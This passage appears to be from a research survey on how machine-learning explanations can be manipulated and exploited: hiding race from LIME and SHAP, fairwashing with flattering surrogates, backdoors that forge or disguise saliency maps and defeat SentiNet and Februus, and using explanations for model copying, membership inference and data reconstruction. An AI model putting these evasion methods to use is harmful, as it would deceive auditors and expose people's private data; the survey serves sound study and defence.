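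Slack and colleagues used three public datasets and held back a tenth of each for testing. COMPAS holds records of defendants in a Florida county, with scores for their risk of reoffending. Communities and Crime describes American communities and their rates of violent crime, and German Credit describes loan applicants. An attack on a record succeeded if the explainer ranked an innocuous feature first instead of race or gender.

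| Dataset | Records | Hidden feature | Success against LIME | Success against SHAP | Biased decisions kept, LIME version | Biased decisions kept, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 | race | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | race | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | gender | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

For one COMPAS defendant, LIME originally gave race a weight of −0.42 and every other feature a weight of about zero. After the attack, it gave race a weight of zero and the unrelated feature a weight of 0.42.

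The last column shows that the attack on SHAP worked less well than its success rate suggests. On Communities and Crime, the attacker hid race completely, but a quarter of the decisions on real records no longer followed the biased rule. If the innocent rule matched the biased one half the time by chance, the detector mistook about half of the real communities for altered records. SHAP's altered records are harder to recognise than LIME's because they keep some of the original values and take the rest from typical records.

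The attack on SHAP also weakened when the innocent rule used two unrelated features. Its success rate fell to 67 per cent on COMPAS and 71 per cent on Communities and Crime. SHAP's values must add up to the prediction, so it tends to spread credit over several features when no single one decides the outcome.

Slack and colleagues then varied the quality of the detector on COMPAS, measured by the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. LIME resisted the attack until the score reached about 0.8 and was very vulnerable beyond that. The attack began to work on SHAP at about 0.45, but only a very accurate detector hid race completely. Changing the width of LIME's neighbourhood or the number of SHAP's typical records made no difference. But models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so the attacker has to know which explainer the auditor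 will run. The tests used LIME without its default division of features into quartiles, so they don't directly cover LIME's default version for tabular data.

*Don't Trust Your Eyes* (Geirhos et al., 2023) applied the same idea to feature visualisations, which are images generated to activate one unit of a network as strongly as possible. These images look unlike photographs, so an attacker can add a circuit to the network that detects them and makes the visualisation show something arbitrary, without changing how the network handles photographs.

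An attacker can also fool LIME without detecting anything. LIME explains the model's probability, while customers usually judge a model by its decisions. Suppose the lender accepts anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is 50 per cent or more. For everyone the lender refuses, its model could report a chance of 30 per cent plus 2 percentage points for each unit of years employed. The decisions would stay the same, but if the model also refused all of LIME's variants of an application, LIME would report that only years employed mattered. Noppel describes attacks that use this principle, called Makrut attacks, which he and his colleagues tested on photographs and on COMPAS. The attacks suppressed relevant features, hid sensitive ones, and moved the highlighting away from a backdoor trigger.

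Makrut attacks also work through data poisoning alone. The attacker adds training examples altered the way LIME alters its inputs, with labels that teach the model the false response the attacker wants. For LIME, this fairly directly answers the question about poisoning that Noppel and Wressnegger had left open.

### Keeping the explainer's inputs realistic

If a model's hidden behaviour appears only on realistic inputs, an explainer should use realistic inputs. Baniecki and Biecek describe several defences built on this idea and report that all of them are effective against Slack and colleagues' attack. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues draw SHAP's replacement values from records close to the one being explained, and tested this on COMPAS, two other tabular datasets and handwritten digits. Blesch and colleagues fill in the withheld features with *knockoffs*, artificial values generated to preserve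 the correlations in real data, and tested them on credit data. Shrotri and colleagues let the user of LIME rule out impossible combinations. A large difference between the restricted and unrestricted explanations is a sign that the model was designed to mislead the explainer.

Carmichael and Scheirer filter the altered inputs that the explainer generates, without changing how it samples them. Their program scores how unusual each altered input is by comparing it with its nearest neighbours among records with the same predicted class. If the scores as a whole differ too much from those of real records, the program reports an attack, and it can remove the most unusual inputs before computing the explanation. In an example from the Communities and Crime dataset, removing them brought race back to the top of the SHAP explanation, although Baniecki and Biecek describe the recovery as partial.

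Slack and colleagues' experiment with weaker detectors is a reason to expect such defences to work even against an attacker who knows about them. As altered inputs become more realistic, every detector gets worse at recognising them, including one trained on the defended explainer's own inputs. But perfect realism is impossible, and even quite poor detectors start to fool SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025), a more recent attempt to protect both LIME and SHAP, still uses Slack and colleagues' COMPAS results as its reference point.

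Realistic sampling can give credit to features that the model ignores, even when nobody is cheating. Where race and postcode are correlated, a lender that bases its scores only on postcodes could appear to use race, and one that uses only race could shift part of the blame to postcodes.

### Choosing a flattering surrogate

A company can publish a misleading summary of its model without changing the model itself. *Fairwashing* (2019) presents LaundryML, a program that searches through many rule lists (short series of if-then rules) for ones that closely imitate the company's model and look fair. The lists can summarize the whole model or explain a single decision. In experiments on real datasets, LaundryML found suitable lists.

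High fidelity is weak protection against a surrogate that hides a gap between groups. Suppose a lender gets equally many applications from men and women, and accepts 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. A surrogate that accepts 50 per cent of both groups has to differ from the lender on at least 10 per cent of each, so its fidelity can be as high as 90 per cent. In general, with groups of equal size, hiding a gap can lower fidelity by as little as half the gap. Whether a short rule list comes close to this limit depends on the data.

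Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, studied this trade-off and found that a misleading surrogate built to justify the decisions on one group of people also justified later decisions on others. Surrogates built for one model also worked for different models. They conclude that detection will be difficult in practice, and propose measuring the risk by the range of unfairness among all surrogates with high fidelity. In the example, a surrogate with 90 per cent fidelity could show any gap from 0 to 40 points, so its apparent fairness is weak evidence that the lender is fair.

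A company may be able to mislead people without a false summary. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that explainers often disagree, and that a provider can return whichever answer suits it. A bank that favours one demographic group could tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with twice her income, and not mention that she would also have got it as a member of the favoured group. Both explanations could be true. The small lender had a similar choice among its four explainers.

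### Choosing the comparison data

Whoever picks SHAP's background records influences the result. Suppose that 20 per cent of applicants live in the postcodes where the dishonest lender subtracts 0.7 from the score. If postcode is independent of the other features, its SHAP value for an applicant who lives there is −0.7 × (1 − 0.2) = −0.56. If 90 per cent of the background records the lender picks come from those postcodes, the value shrinks to −0.07.

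An auditor who knows the true share would notice such a crude choice. Laberge and colleagues therefore looked for biased samples that resemble the full data as closely as possible, and used them to attack SHAP summaries of whole models on COMPAS and three other tabular datasets. Baniecki and Biecek had earlier attacked SHAP by altering the background records with a genetic algorithm, and they report that Laberge's team manipulated it more successfully.

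In the postcode example, the lender can shift the SHAP value only slightly without risking detection. Among 50 honestly drawn records, about 10 would come from the penalised postcodes. A sample with as many as 16 might pass as chance, but it would change the SHAP value only from −0.56 to about −0.48. That shift could still matter if two features are nearly tied and the auditor looks only at the ranking.

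Baniecki and colleagues attacked partial-dependence plots. A plot for sex shows the model's average prediction when every record is set to male and then to female, while the other columns stay as they are, so the result depends on those columns too. For a model that predicts heart attacks, the attackers altered only three other columns and could make sex look either influential or unimportant. An auditor who checked only the column for sex would have found nothing wrong. In both this attack and the attack on SHAP, the company supplies the data for the explainer. An auditor who draws the records independently prevents the company from choosing that data.

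### Backdoors that control the explanation

A supplier that falsifies every explanation gives customers many chances to notice, but a backdoor misleads only when the trigger is present. Adding a trigger also takes almost no computation, whereas Noppel measured about 90 seconds for a search that alters ten pictures to forge their GradCAM maps.

He and his colleagues worked with CIFAR-10 and a small network, ResNet20, that classified 91.9 per cent of pictures correctly. They assumed that the attacker controls the training. The trigger was a 4 × 4 pixel white square with a black border in a 32 × 32 pixel picture. They fine-tuned the network on clean and triggered pictures with a loss like Heo and colleagues', but used different target maps for the two kinds of picture, and the maps for clean pictures had to stay unchanged. They attacked gradient explanations, GradCAM and Relevance-CAM, which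 combines ideas from GradCAM and relevance propagation.

In the prediction-preserving variant, a triggered picture kept its class, but its explanation map showed a square. Accuracy stayed above 91 per cent on clean pictures. On triggered pictures it fell to about 89 per cent for the two CAM methods and to 82 per cent for the gradient method. A single network could hold four triggers, each producing a different false map.

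In the dual variant, the trigger changed the class to "automobile" and the map to a square, a fixed random pattern or the inverse of the true map. The model classified at least 99 per cent of triggered pictures as automobiles. The random pattern worked almost perfectly against the CAM methods. An analyst who saw it might well conclude that the explainer was broken and set the picture aside. The attackers found it harder to highlight large regions in gradient maps, which consist of scattered bright points.

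In the explanation-preserving variant, the trigger changed the predicted class but left the saliency map as it would have been without the trigger. An earlier version of the work, *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), called this variant "full-disguise". The trigger changed the predicted class of at least 99.8 per cent of pictures from classes other than the target. This variant is the most dangerous for defenders who use saliency maps to search for triggers.

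Noppel and colleagues tested this variant against two such defences. SentiNet, by Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, cuts out the region that GradCAM highlights, pastes it onto clean pictures and checks whether their predicted classes change. For comparison, it also pastes in a noise patch of the same shape. Februus removes the highlighted region from every picture and fills the hole using a generative network. Both defences depend on GradCAM highlighting the trigger.

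| Measure | Ordinary backdoor | Explanation-preserving backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between SentiNet's region and the trigger (1 = complete) | 0.62 to 0.74 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Accuracy in separating triggered from clean pictures with SentiNet's measurements | 99 to 100% | 56 to 65% |
| Attack success before Februus | 100% | 99.9% |
| Attack success after Februus | 6% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy on clean pictures before and after Februus | 92.5%, 85.6% | 91.4%, 84.0% |

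SentiNet was nearly useless against the disguised backdoor because it separated the pictures about as well as guessing, which would get half of them right. Februus had no effect on the backdoor and lowered accuracy by about 7 points. In 2021, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had already proposed a backdoor to evade SentiNet.

These results depend on the attacker knowing which explainer the defence uses. A network trained to fool the gradient did not fool the CAM methods, and attacks transferred only partially between GradCAM and Relevance-CAM. But Noppel and colleagues trained one network that fooled all three. Choosing an explainer at random therefore protects an operator only if the options include one the attacker did not train against.

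Noise was no better as a defence. When Noppel and colleagues added it to the pictures, accuracy on clean pictures started to fall at a tenth of the noise level that began to disable the trigger. SmoothGrad slightly weakened the attack, but they restored the attack's effect by including SmoothGrad in the training.

### A disguised Android app

Noppel and colleagues also tried the dual variant on malware, using 129,728 Android apps, about a tenth of them malicious. They attacked Drebin, a detection system that describes each app by features such as its permissions and the web addresses in its code. The classifier was a neural network with two hidden layers. They used the ten addresses that occurred least often in the training data as the trigger, because a malware author can add an unused address without breaking the app. The false explanation listed the ten most common features of harmless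 apps.

Over ten runs, every malicious app with the trigger passed as harmless. The ten most important features in each app's explanation were almost always exactly the ten that the attackers had chosen. An analyst checking why an app had passed would find requests for internet access and other routine features.

On apps without the trigger, the altered classifier's F1 score was 0.67, compared with 0.68 for the original, but its precision (the share of alarms that were correct) fell from 66 to 57 per cent. A customer who had tested the original might notice the extra false alarms. An analyst might also grow suspicious if many apps came with the same ten features, but the experiment included no analysts, so it did not test this.

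### Splitting the attack in two

The composite attack in Noppel's 2026 thesis needs less control over training, because the attacker only has to add mislabeled pictures containing the trigger to the training data. The attacker later forges the explanation map by faintly changing the pixels around the trigger, so each picture can have its own false explanation.

Noppel tested this on CIFAR-10 with poisoned pictures equal to 1 per cent of the training set and the usual limit of about 3 per cent on changes to each pixel value. The attack changed the class of practically every picture. When the target was the clean picture's map, GradCAM's map came within 0.001 of it by mean squared distance, compared with 0.124 for the backdoor alone. Faint changes to the picture without a backdoor produced the desired class for 31 per cent of pictures in the same test.

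The disguise is less reliable than the trigger. Noppel computed the faint changes for one network and tried them on two others trained the same way. The triggers still worked on at least 99.8 per cent of pictures, but the maps were about as far from the target as if he had made no changes. The attacker therefore needs the internals of the deployed network to forge the explanation. Even with them, when Noppel tried to move the highlighting to the opposite corner, GradCAM's region still covered 39 per cent of the trigger at the lowest threshold and 5 per cent at the middle one.

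### Defences against backdoors since 2023

Baniecki and Biecek's finding that no defence clearly addressed backdoors is no longer quite true. Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag proposed one in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024), aimed at batch normalisation. A batch-normalisation layer rescales the signal Z inside the network to

γ × (Z − μ) / √(σ + ε) + β

where μ and σ are the mean and variance that the layer recorded during training, γ and β are learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. All but Z are fixed once training ends, so a customer who receives a tampered network also receives the values that the attacker's training produced. Kadir and colleagues replace these layers with ones that normalise each channel of the signal separately. Noppel points out that this changes the network's architecture, which his own threat model does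 not allow the customer to do. A customer with the network's files could do it anyway, but someone who rents access to a remote model could not.

The thesis also tests adversarial training against faint changes like those in composite attacks. Noppel found that ordinary adversarial training, which attacks only the predictions, was enough to stabilise GradCAM maps. It took 91 to 96 seconds in his tests, while versions that also attacked the explanations took about 600. This result supports the view that robust models give robust explanations more than Sinha and colleagues' results on text did, though it covers only one explainer. Against a composite attack, adversarial training would at most remove the disguise and leave the backdoor working. Noppel knows of no input-cleaning method designed to remove attacks on explanations.

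### What an auditor needs besides queries

An auditor could find the bias in the models that Slack and colleagues hid from LIME without using an explainer. The models gave one prediction to every African American defendant and the opposite to everyone else, so comparing the predictions for real defendants by race would reveal it. The experiment shows that explanations can fail as evidence, but an audit can use other evidence too. It is harder to audit a lender whose acceptance rates differ between groups partly because incomes do. Counting decisions can't separate the effect of income from the effect of bias, and auditors most want an explanation they can trust in cases like this.

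The auditor should control the test by choosing the explainer, drawing the background records and sending queries that look like ordinary customers' applications. But realistic queries alone cannot distinguish models that agree on all real data, such as those Anders and colleagues constructed, and Slack and colleagues' models recognise unrealistic queries. Sending more queries of either kind doesn't resolve this. According to Baniecki and Biecek, Le Merrer and Trédan's experiments needed an impractically large number of queries to expose a remote service that gave false reasons for its decisions.

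Heo and colleagues argue that a regulator could not detect their manipulation without the original model or the training data, which companies seldom disclose. Their own pixel test suggests that an auditor could sometimes detect it using only queries, by disturbing the pixels that a map highlights and checking whether the prediction changes. However, the disturbed pictures are unnatural, and a supplier could train a network to recognise them. An auditor with the weights and the code would easily find a separate detector like the one Slack and colleagues used, but might miss the same behaviour spread over the weights of a neural network.

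An auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger has little hope of finding it by trial and error, because even a patch of 4 × 4 colour pixels can take more than 10¹¹⁵ forms. Inspecting the training data would help more in the composite attack, where about 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures would have a poisoned copy with the same small square. When the attacker controls the whole training process, the auditor may not receive the data that was actually used. The operator then has to keep checking the model on suspicious inputs collected in use, because a backdoor may be detectable only when someone triggers it.

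Even a complete inspection covers only the model the company hands over. Noppel and Wressnegger's system manipulator can submit an unmanipulated model and run another. To rule this out, an auditor would have to collect decisions that customers received and check that the inspected model reproduces them.

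## Experiments that use explanations to copy models and recover data

Accurate explanations can still let attackers copy a company's model or expose its customers' data. The theorems on gradients and counterfactuals prove this for simple models and mostly exact answers. Experimenters have also tested such attacks on larger models, with approximate explanations and attackers who know less about the data.

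### Marginal leakage

When an attack that uses explanations succeeds, the predictions alone might have been nearly enough. Oksuz and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure *marginal leakage*, which is how much better an attack does with the explanation than without it, all else held equal:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

Here A is the attack, o is the predictions, e is the explanations, K is what the attacker already knows and Q is the number of queries. M is any measure of success that rises as the attack improves, such as the fidelity of a copied model.

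If the small lender also publishes exact scores, its gradient reveals little extra, because it saves an attacker only three queries. The gradient reveals more if the lender otherwise returns only "accept" or "refuse".

Few experiments isolate this quantity. Yan and colleagues came close by training copies of image classifiers on predictions alone and on predictions plus feature attributions. Oksuz and colleagues report that the attributions raised the copies' accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and 1.53 on FashionMNIST, but by up to 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100. The gains were probably smaller on MNIST and FashionMNIST because these datasets are easier, so copies trained on predictions alone were already accurate.

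### Five ways to obtain an explanation

Oksuz and colleagues found five ways in which attackers get hold of explanations:

| Source of the explanation | Example | If the lender stops explaining its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The service | The attacker applies for a loan and receives a counterfactual | The attacker gets no more |
| The attacker's own work | The attacker trains a copy on the lender's decisions and runs SHAP on the copy | Nothing changes |
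| Someone else's report | The attacker steals another applicant's SHAP report | Old reports still exist |
| Privileged access | An employee computes explanations from internal files | Nothing changes |
| A released global model | The lender publishes a readable surrogate of its model | The published surrogate still exists |

Attackers can derive their own explanations from a model's predictions. These explanations add no information, but they can improve an attack by helping the attacker make better use of the predictions. Yan and colleagues found that they gave attackers part of the advantage that released explanations did, so a company can't rely on switching explanations off.

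The person at risk also differs. Someone who queries a service usually submits a record they already have to get at the model or its training data, while someone who steals a report wants the private figures of the person it describes.

### Counterfactuals as training data

Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, copied neural networks they had trained on three public datasets: Adult Income, COMPAS and a set of Taiwanese credit-card records. Adult Income comes from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

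The attacker sends records to the service and receives a decision and a counterfactual for each. The attacker then trains a new network on both, so 1,000 queries yield 2,000 labelled examples, with equal numbers on each side of the boundary. On Adult Income, the copies reached the following fidelity:

| What the attacker knows about the data | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Has real records from the same source | 89% | 94–95% |
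| Knows how each feature is distributed, but not how features are related | 86% | 93–94% |
| Knows only which values are allowed | 82% | 84–86% |

With real records and 1,000 queries, fidelity was 92 to 94 per cent on COMPAS and 98 to 99 per cent on the credit-card data. Knowing the design of the original network made little difference.

For comparison, Aïvodji and colleagues trained baseline copies on decisions alone. On Adult Income, the baseline's fidelity was only 81 per cent after 8,059 queries. Its accuracy was 76 per cent, but a copy that gave everyone the same answer would have done as well, because about 76 per cent of the people in the dataset earned $50,000 or less. The credit-card baseline was 78 per cent accurate, which was again about the share of people with the more common outcome. On COMPAS, the baseline's fidelity rose from 71 to 85 per cent when the attacker tried several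 network designs and kept the best. The baselines were therefore probably poorly trained, and the comparison exaggerates the marginal leakage. The bottom row of the table is also less impressive beside the Adult Income baseline, since 84 to 86 per cent is only a few points higher.

The copies based on counterfactuals were still close to the originals, and they got closer when the service returned three, five or seven different counterfactuals per query. This variety helps applicants because it gives them a choice of what to change.

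A counterfactual usually lies just past the boundary, while the record it explains may be far on the other side. Suppose an attacker sees that the lender refuses an applicant with a debt of 2 and would accept her with a debt of 0.5. A copy that puts its cut-off halfway, at 1.25, would accept many people whom the lender refuses. To correct this, Wang and colleagues' DualCF attack also asks for the counterfactual of the counterfactual. This returns a refused point close to the lender's cut-off, so the copy can place its own much more accurately. Oksuz and colleagues report that DualCF copied models with fewer queries than the one-sided attack.

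### Copying image classifiers without images

An attacker who has no suitable pictures can train a second network, called a generator, to produce pictures on which the copy and the original disagree. The attacker then trains the copy on the original's outputs for those pictures. To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how small changes in a picture affect the original's output. Without explanations, the attacker has to estimate this from many predictions.

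A service that returns gradients supplies the missing information directly. *MEGEX* (Miura, Shibahara and Yanai, 2022) uses these gradients to copy a model. Oksuz and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 it needed 2.5 million queries to produce a copy with 81 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 million for the earlier attack without explanations. With 20 million queries, MEGEX reached 92 per cent. Miura's team ran the earlier attack with closely matched networks and training, so the eightfold reduction in queries is fairly good evidence of marginal leakage from the explanations.

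Even 2.5 million queries is 50 for every picture in CIFAR-10's training set, and a service would almost certainly notice that many from one customer. The attack was also less effective when the service returned processed gradients. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped it on FashionMNIST and on photographs of house numbers, but less on CIFAR-10. An operator can't rely on processed gradients for protection, because Milli and colleagues found that SmoothGrad helped their attacker about as much as the raw gradient.

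### LIME and SHAP as guides to the next query

Before their review of privacy attacks, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023) built an attack of their own, *AUTOLYCUS*. It targets readable models, such as decision trees and logistic regression, whose owners keep them behind a query service. The attacker knows the type of model and the range of each feature, and has one to five sample records per class.

The attacker submits a sample record and reads its three most important features from the explanation. LIME also reports a threshold for each feature. In a crop-selection example, one humidity threshold was 88.5, so the attacker lowered the record's humidity from 91.71 to 88.49 and submitted the altered record. SHAP gives no thresholds, so the attacker shifts each feature by a fixed step. After repeating this many times, the attacker trains a copy of the model on the collected labels.

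| Dataset and model | Queries | Fidelity | Queries an earlier attack needed for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, decision tree (LIME) | 10 | 100% | 246 |
| Iris, logistic regression (LIME) | 100 | 100% | 644 |
| Adult Income, logistic regression (SHAP) | 1,000 | 99.8% | 1,485 |
| Adult Income, decision tree (SHAP) | 1,000 | 93.7% | 18,323 |

These comparisons don't measure how much more explanations reveal than predictions alone. The figures for the earlier attacks come from other papers, and those attacks aimed for an exact copy of the model, which takes more queries than a close one. The Iris dataset is also an easy target because it contains only 150 flowers, with four measurements each.

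As a baseline, Oksuz and colleagues trained a copy on the sample records without querying the service. On a breast cancer dataset, the baseline could produce good copies if the attacker had enough real records. On a mushroom dataset, the attack with SHAP hardly improved on the baseline, except for logistic regression. With LIME, the attack copied the decision tree and logistic regression almost perfectly.

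The attack fails on images because LIME and SHAP, applied to single pixels, give them all about the same importance, so the attacker doesn't know which one to change. Changing any single pixel also rarely alters the class. An explainer that scores whole regions might help more, but the attacker would need a different way of choosing queries.

Ma and colleagues extended copying to models that take graphs as input, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. Oksuz and colleagues report that explanations raised the copy's fidelity by 11.6 points on one chemical dataset, and that the gain varied with the network and the explainer.

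### Membership inference

Membership in a training set can be sensitive in itself. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, anyone who learns that a man's record was in the training data learns that he had cancer.

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) was the first paper to show that explanations can reveal whether a record was in a model's training data. A model tends to be more confident about the records it was trained on, especially if it overfits by learning quirks of those records that don't hold for others. Training records then lie farther from the decision boundary than new ones, and the gradient at those records is often smaller.

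In a logistic model, for example, the gradient is the model's weights multiplied by p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.0099 for an applicant with p = 0.99 and 0.24 for one with p = 0.6, about 24 times as large. An attacker could guess that applicants with very small gradients were in the training data. But if the lender also publishes p, the marginal leakage from the size of the gradient is zero. In deep networks, gradient size and p are less closely related, so the gradient may reveal something more.

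Shokri's team measured the variance of the numbers in each explanation and used it to guess whether the record was in the model's training data. A classifier trained on the whole explanation did slightly better. Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation generally leaked less than the raw gradient. Leakage also depended on the number of features and classes, and on how much the model overfitted.

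Naretto and colleagues found that a readable global surrogate can also leak membership, sometimes revealing more about who was in the training data than the original model does. Cohen and Giryes inferred membership from self-influence, an estimate of how much a training record affects the model's prediction for that record. Their attack needs access to the model and its training process, so the threat comes mainly from insiders.

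### Counting the right successes

Average accuracy can hide a serious privacy leak. Suppose an attack identifies 1 per cent of the training records with certainty and guesses at random on every other record. In a test with equal numbers of training and non-training records, it is right 50.25 per cent of the time. That looks harmless, but the attacker knows for certain that the people in that 1 per cent were in the training data.

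Researchers therefore report the *true-positive rate* (the share of members that an attack identifies) at a low *false-positive rate* (the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members). Random guessing makes the two rates equal. Many also report the AUC, the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

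Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, used the distance from a record to its counterfactual to infer whether the record was in the training data. A long distance suggests that the record is far from the model's decision boundary and so may have been included. In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker compares how likely the distance would be if the record were in the training data with how likely it would be if it were not.

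Oksuz and colleagues report one of their best results on HELOC, a dataset about home-equity loans, with an AUC of 0.679 and a true-positive rate of 5.13 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. But several tests on Adult Income and on diabetes data were close to chance. These near-chance results support the conclusion that leakage depends on the data, the model and the generator, which is narrower than the conclusion of Pawelczyk and colleagues that many ways of generating counterfactuals leak a significant amount of information.

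If half of the candidates were members, about 84 per cent of the people the HELOC attack flags would be members. If only 1,000 out of 100,000 were, it would flag about 51 members and 990 non-members, so about 5 per cent of those flagged would be members. An attacker with no other information about the candidates could do little with such a list.

*Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect on recordings of brain activity, where adding counterfactuals to a membership attack raised its accuracy from 58 to 77 per cent. The paper doesn't give the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, so it is unclear how many people the attack could identify with confidence.

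### Explanations that guide the test

Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Please Tell Me More*, use the explanation to find the most or least important pixels in a picture, disturb them in stages, and record how the classifier's confidence falls. Disturbing important pixels generally lowers confidence more for pictures from the training set, and a second model learns to recognise the difference.

Oksuz and colleagues report membership-inference AUCs of 0.915 to 0.931 for seven explainers on CIFAR-100, with true-positive rates of 2.2 to 3.7 per cent at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. If half of the candidates were in the training set, at least 95 per cent of those flagged as members at that threshold would be members.

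But Liu's team also ran the attack without explanations, by dividing each picture into segments and altering those. This version still did much better than older attacks, so part of the gain comes from querying the classifier repeatedly with altered pictures. The seven explainers work in very different ways but gave almost the same AUC, which also suggests that the choice of pixels matters less than the repeated queries.

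A related attack by Yao Ma and colleagues needs only the predicted class and up to 500 queries. It targets only records that it estimates to be especially vulnerable, which makes its positive results more reliable but a poor measure of the risk to an average person.

Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, tested 15 explainers on images and measured up to 74.9 per cent more leakage than earlier explanation-based attacks had found. This figure is relative, so if an older attack beat chance by 4 percentage points, a 75 per cent increase would bring that to 7. They also found that an explanation's properties, such as how sensitive it is and how many features it leaves at zero, predicted leakage better than the type of explainer did.

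### Recovering a customer's figures

In *model inversion*, the attacker reconstructs all or part of a private record. Toma and Kikuchi proved that the reconstruction can be exact for linear regression with exact Shapley values. *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (Luo, Jiang and Xiao, 2022) tested approximate Shapley values from commercial tools.

The attacker first submits many records to the service and trains a model that predicts a record's features from its Shapley values. The attacker then obtains another customer's report and runs it through that model. The attack relies on each feature being roughly linear in its Shapley value, at least over short ranges.

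When the relationship is curved, a report may fit more than one record. The lender with the curved debt term gives debts of 0.75 and 2 the same SHAP value, −0.8. An attacker who sees −0.8 would need other information, such as how common each debt is, to choose between them.

Luo's team attacked 2022 or earlier versions of explanation services from Google and Microsoft and of IBM's explanation toolkit. They targeted neural networks, support vector machines, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Oksuz and colleagues report that neural networks were generally the most vulnerable and that the attack recovered important features more reliably than less important ones, as it would from the lender's rounded SHAP values. Luo's team also tested a weaker attacker who had no sample of similar customers' data.

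The average error across features, which was one measure of the attacks' success, can conceal what an attacker learned. Suppose ten features each range from 0 to 1. An attack that recovers a customer's income exactly but misses the other nine features by 0.2 has an average error of 0.18. An attack that misses all ten by 0.18 has the same average error but doesn't reveal the customer's exact income.

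### Reconstructing pictures

Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, trained a network to reconstruct a picture from a classifier's prediction and saliency map for it. They trained it on separate pictures, for which the attacker could get predictions and maps by querying the classifier. They assumed that the attacker then obtains someone else's prediction and map through a data breach, interception or a social media post.

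A list of class probabilities contains almost nothing about where things are in a picture, but a saliency map shows this directly. The attacker's reconstructions were better with maps, and better still with a separate map for each class. A network that preserved the map's two-dimensional layout did better than one that flattened it into a list. When the classifier gave no maps, Zhao's team trained a substitute to produce them, which could also improve the reconstructions.

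One of their measures was structural similarity, which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches in two pictures and is 1 when the pictures are identical. A reconstruction can score high by reproducing the background while leaving a face unrecognisable, and one that scores low may still be enough to identify someone.

### Inferring race or sex

Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, trained a classifier to predict race or sex from feature attributions, using four datasets and four types of model. Oksuz and colleagues report that the explanations worked better for this than the model's predictions. Combining the two did not consistently improve the guesses and sometimes made them worse.

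The attack also worked when the model never received the sensitive attribute, because other features can act as proxies for it. For example, if women in the lender's data have shorter careers on average, the SHAP value for years employed is evidence of an applicant's sex.

This explanation gives evidence of the applicant's sex only to an attacker who doesn't already have her record, because the explainer computes the explanation from that record. When the model lacks the attribute, the danger is therefore mainly to people whose reports reach somebody who hasn't seen their data.

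An accuracy figure for this kind of attack also needs a baseline. If 85 per cent of the people in a dataset are white, guessing "white" every time is 85 per cent accurate.

### Why the results can't be ranked

AUTOLYCUS needed 10 queries and MEGEX needed 2.5 million, but these counts don't show how much more efficient one attack is, because the tasks differed. AUTOLYCUS started from real records and copied a small decision tree that classifies flowers, while MEGEX started with no images and copied a deep network.

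The meaning of "query" varies between experiments. A gradient for a CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, while a counterfactual for Adult Income contains 11. LIME may run the model thousands of times to answer one request, so the attacks would rank differently by number of requests than by number of model runs.

The researchers also chose which records to attack in different ways. Pawelczyk's team estimated the risk across a whole dataset, while Yao Ma's team searched for vulnerable records. Oksuz and colleagues therefore propose a shared benchmark that fixes the task and the attacker's knowledge, and varies whether the service returns labels, scores, attributions or counterfactuals. This would measure how much additional information each type of output leaks.

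### Private training

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect what a computation releases. In its simplest form, adding or removing one training record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. The usual way to train a network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which caps each record's influence on every training step and adds random noise. Its guarantee also allows a small probability of failure.

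If we ignore that probability, the true-positive rate of any membership attack is at most e^ε times its false-positive rate. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, no attack can identify more than about 0.27 per cent of the members. With ε = 8 the factor is almost 3,000, so the guarantee rules out practically nothing at this false-positive rate.

Patel, Shokri and Zick (2022), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, point out that an explanation computed only from a differentially private model keeps the model's privacy guarantee. But many explainers also use other records. If the lender computes SHAP values by comparing applicants with real customers, training the model privately does not protect those customers. Patel's team therefore designed explanations that also protect the comparison data. Privacy losses add up over repeated answers. A hundred separate explanations,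 each with ε = 0.1, can add up to a total ε of 10, so the team's method tries to keep the loss from each one as small as possible.

Private training does little to stop anyone from copying the model or working out an applicant's figures from her SHAP report.

Liu's team found that practical settings of DP-SGD weakened membership attacks but could badly damage the model's predictions and explanations. Pawelczyk's team warned that noisy training can move the model's decision boundary and make counterfactual advice less useful. Other methods that reduce overfitting, such as stopping training early, do less damage but don't guarantee privacy.

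### Noise, masking and private counterfactuals

A company can also alter the explanation before releasing it. Ben Hmida and colleagues limited extreme values in the explanations, hid some of the numbers and added noise. Oksuz and colleagues report that these changes reduced membership leakage by 46.5 to 95 per cent, while the explanations lost at most 3.3 per cent of their usefulness on average. This is the most encouraging result for altered explanations, though it covers only images and membership inference.

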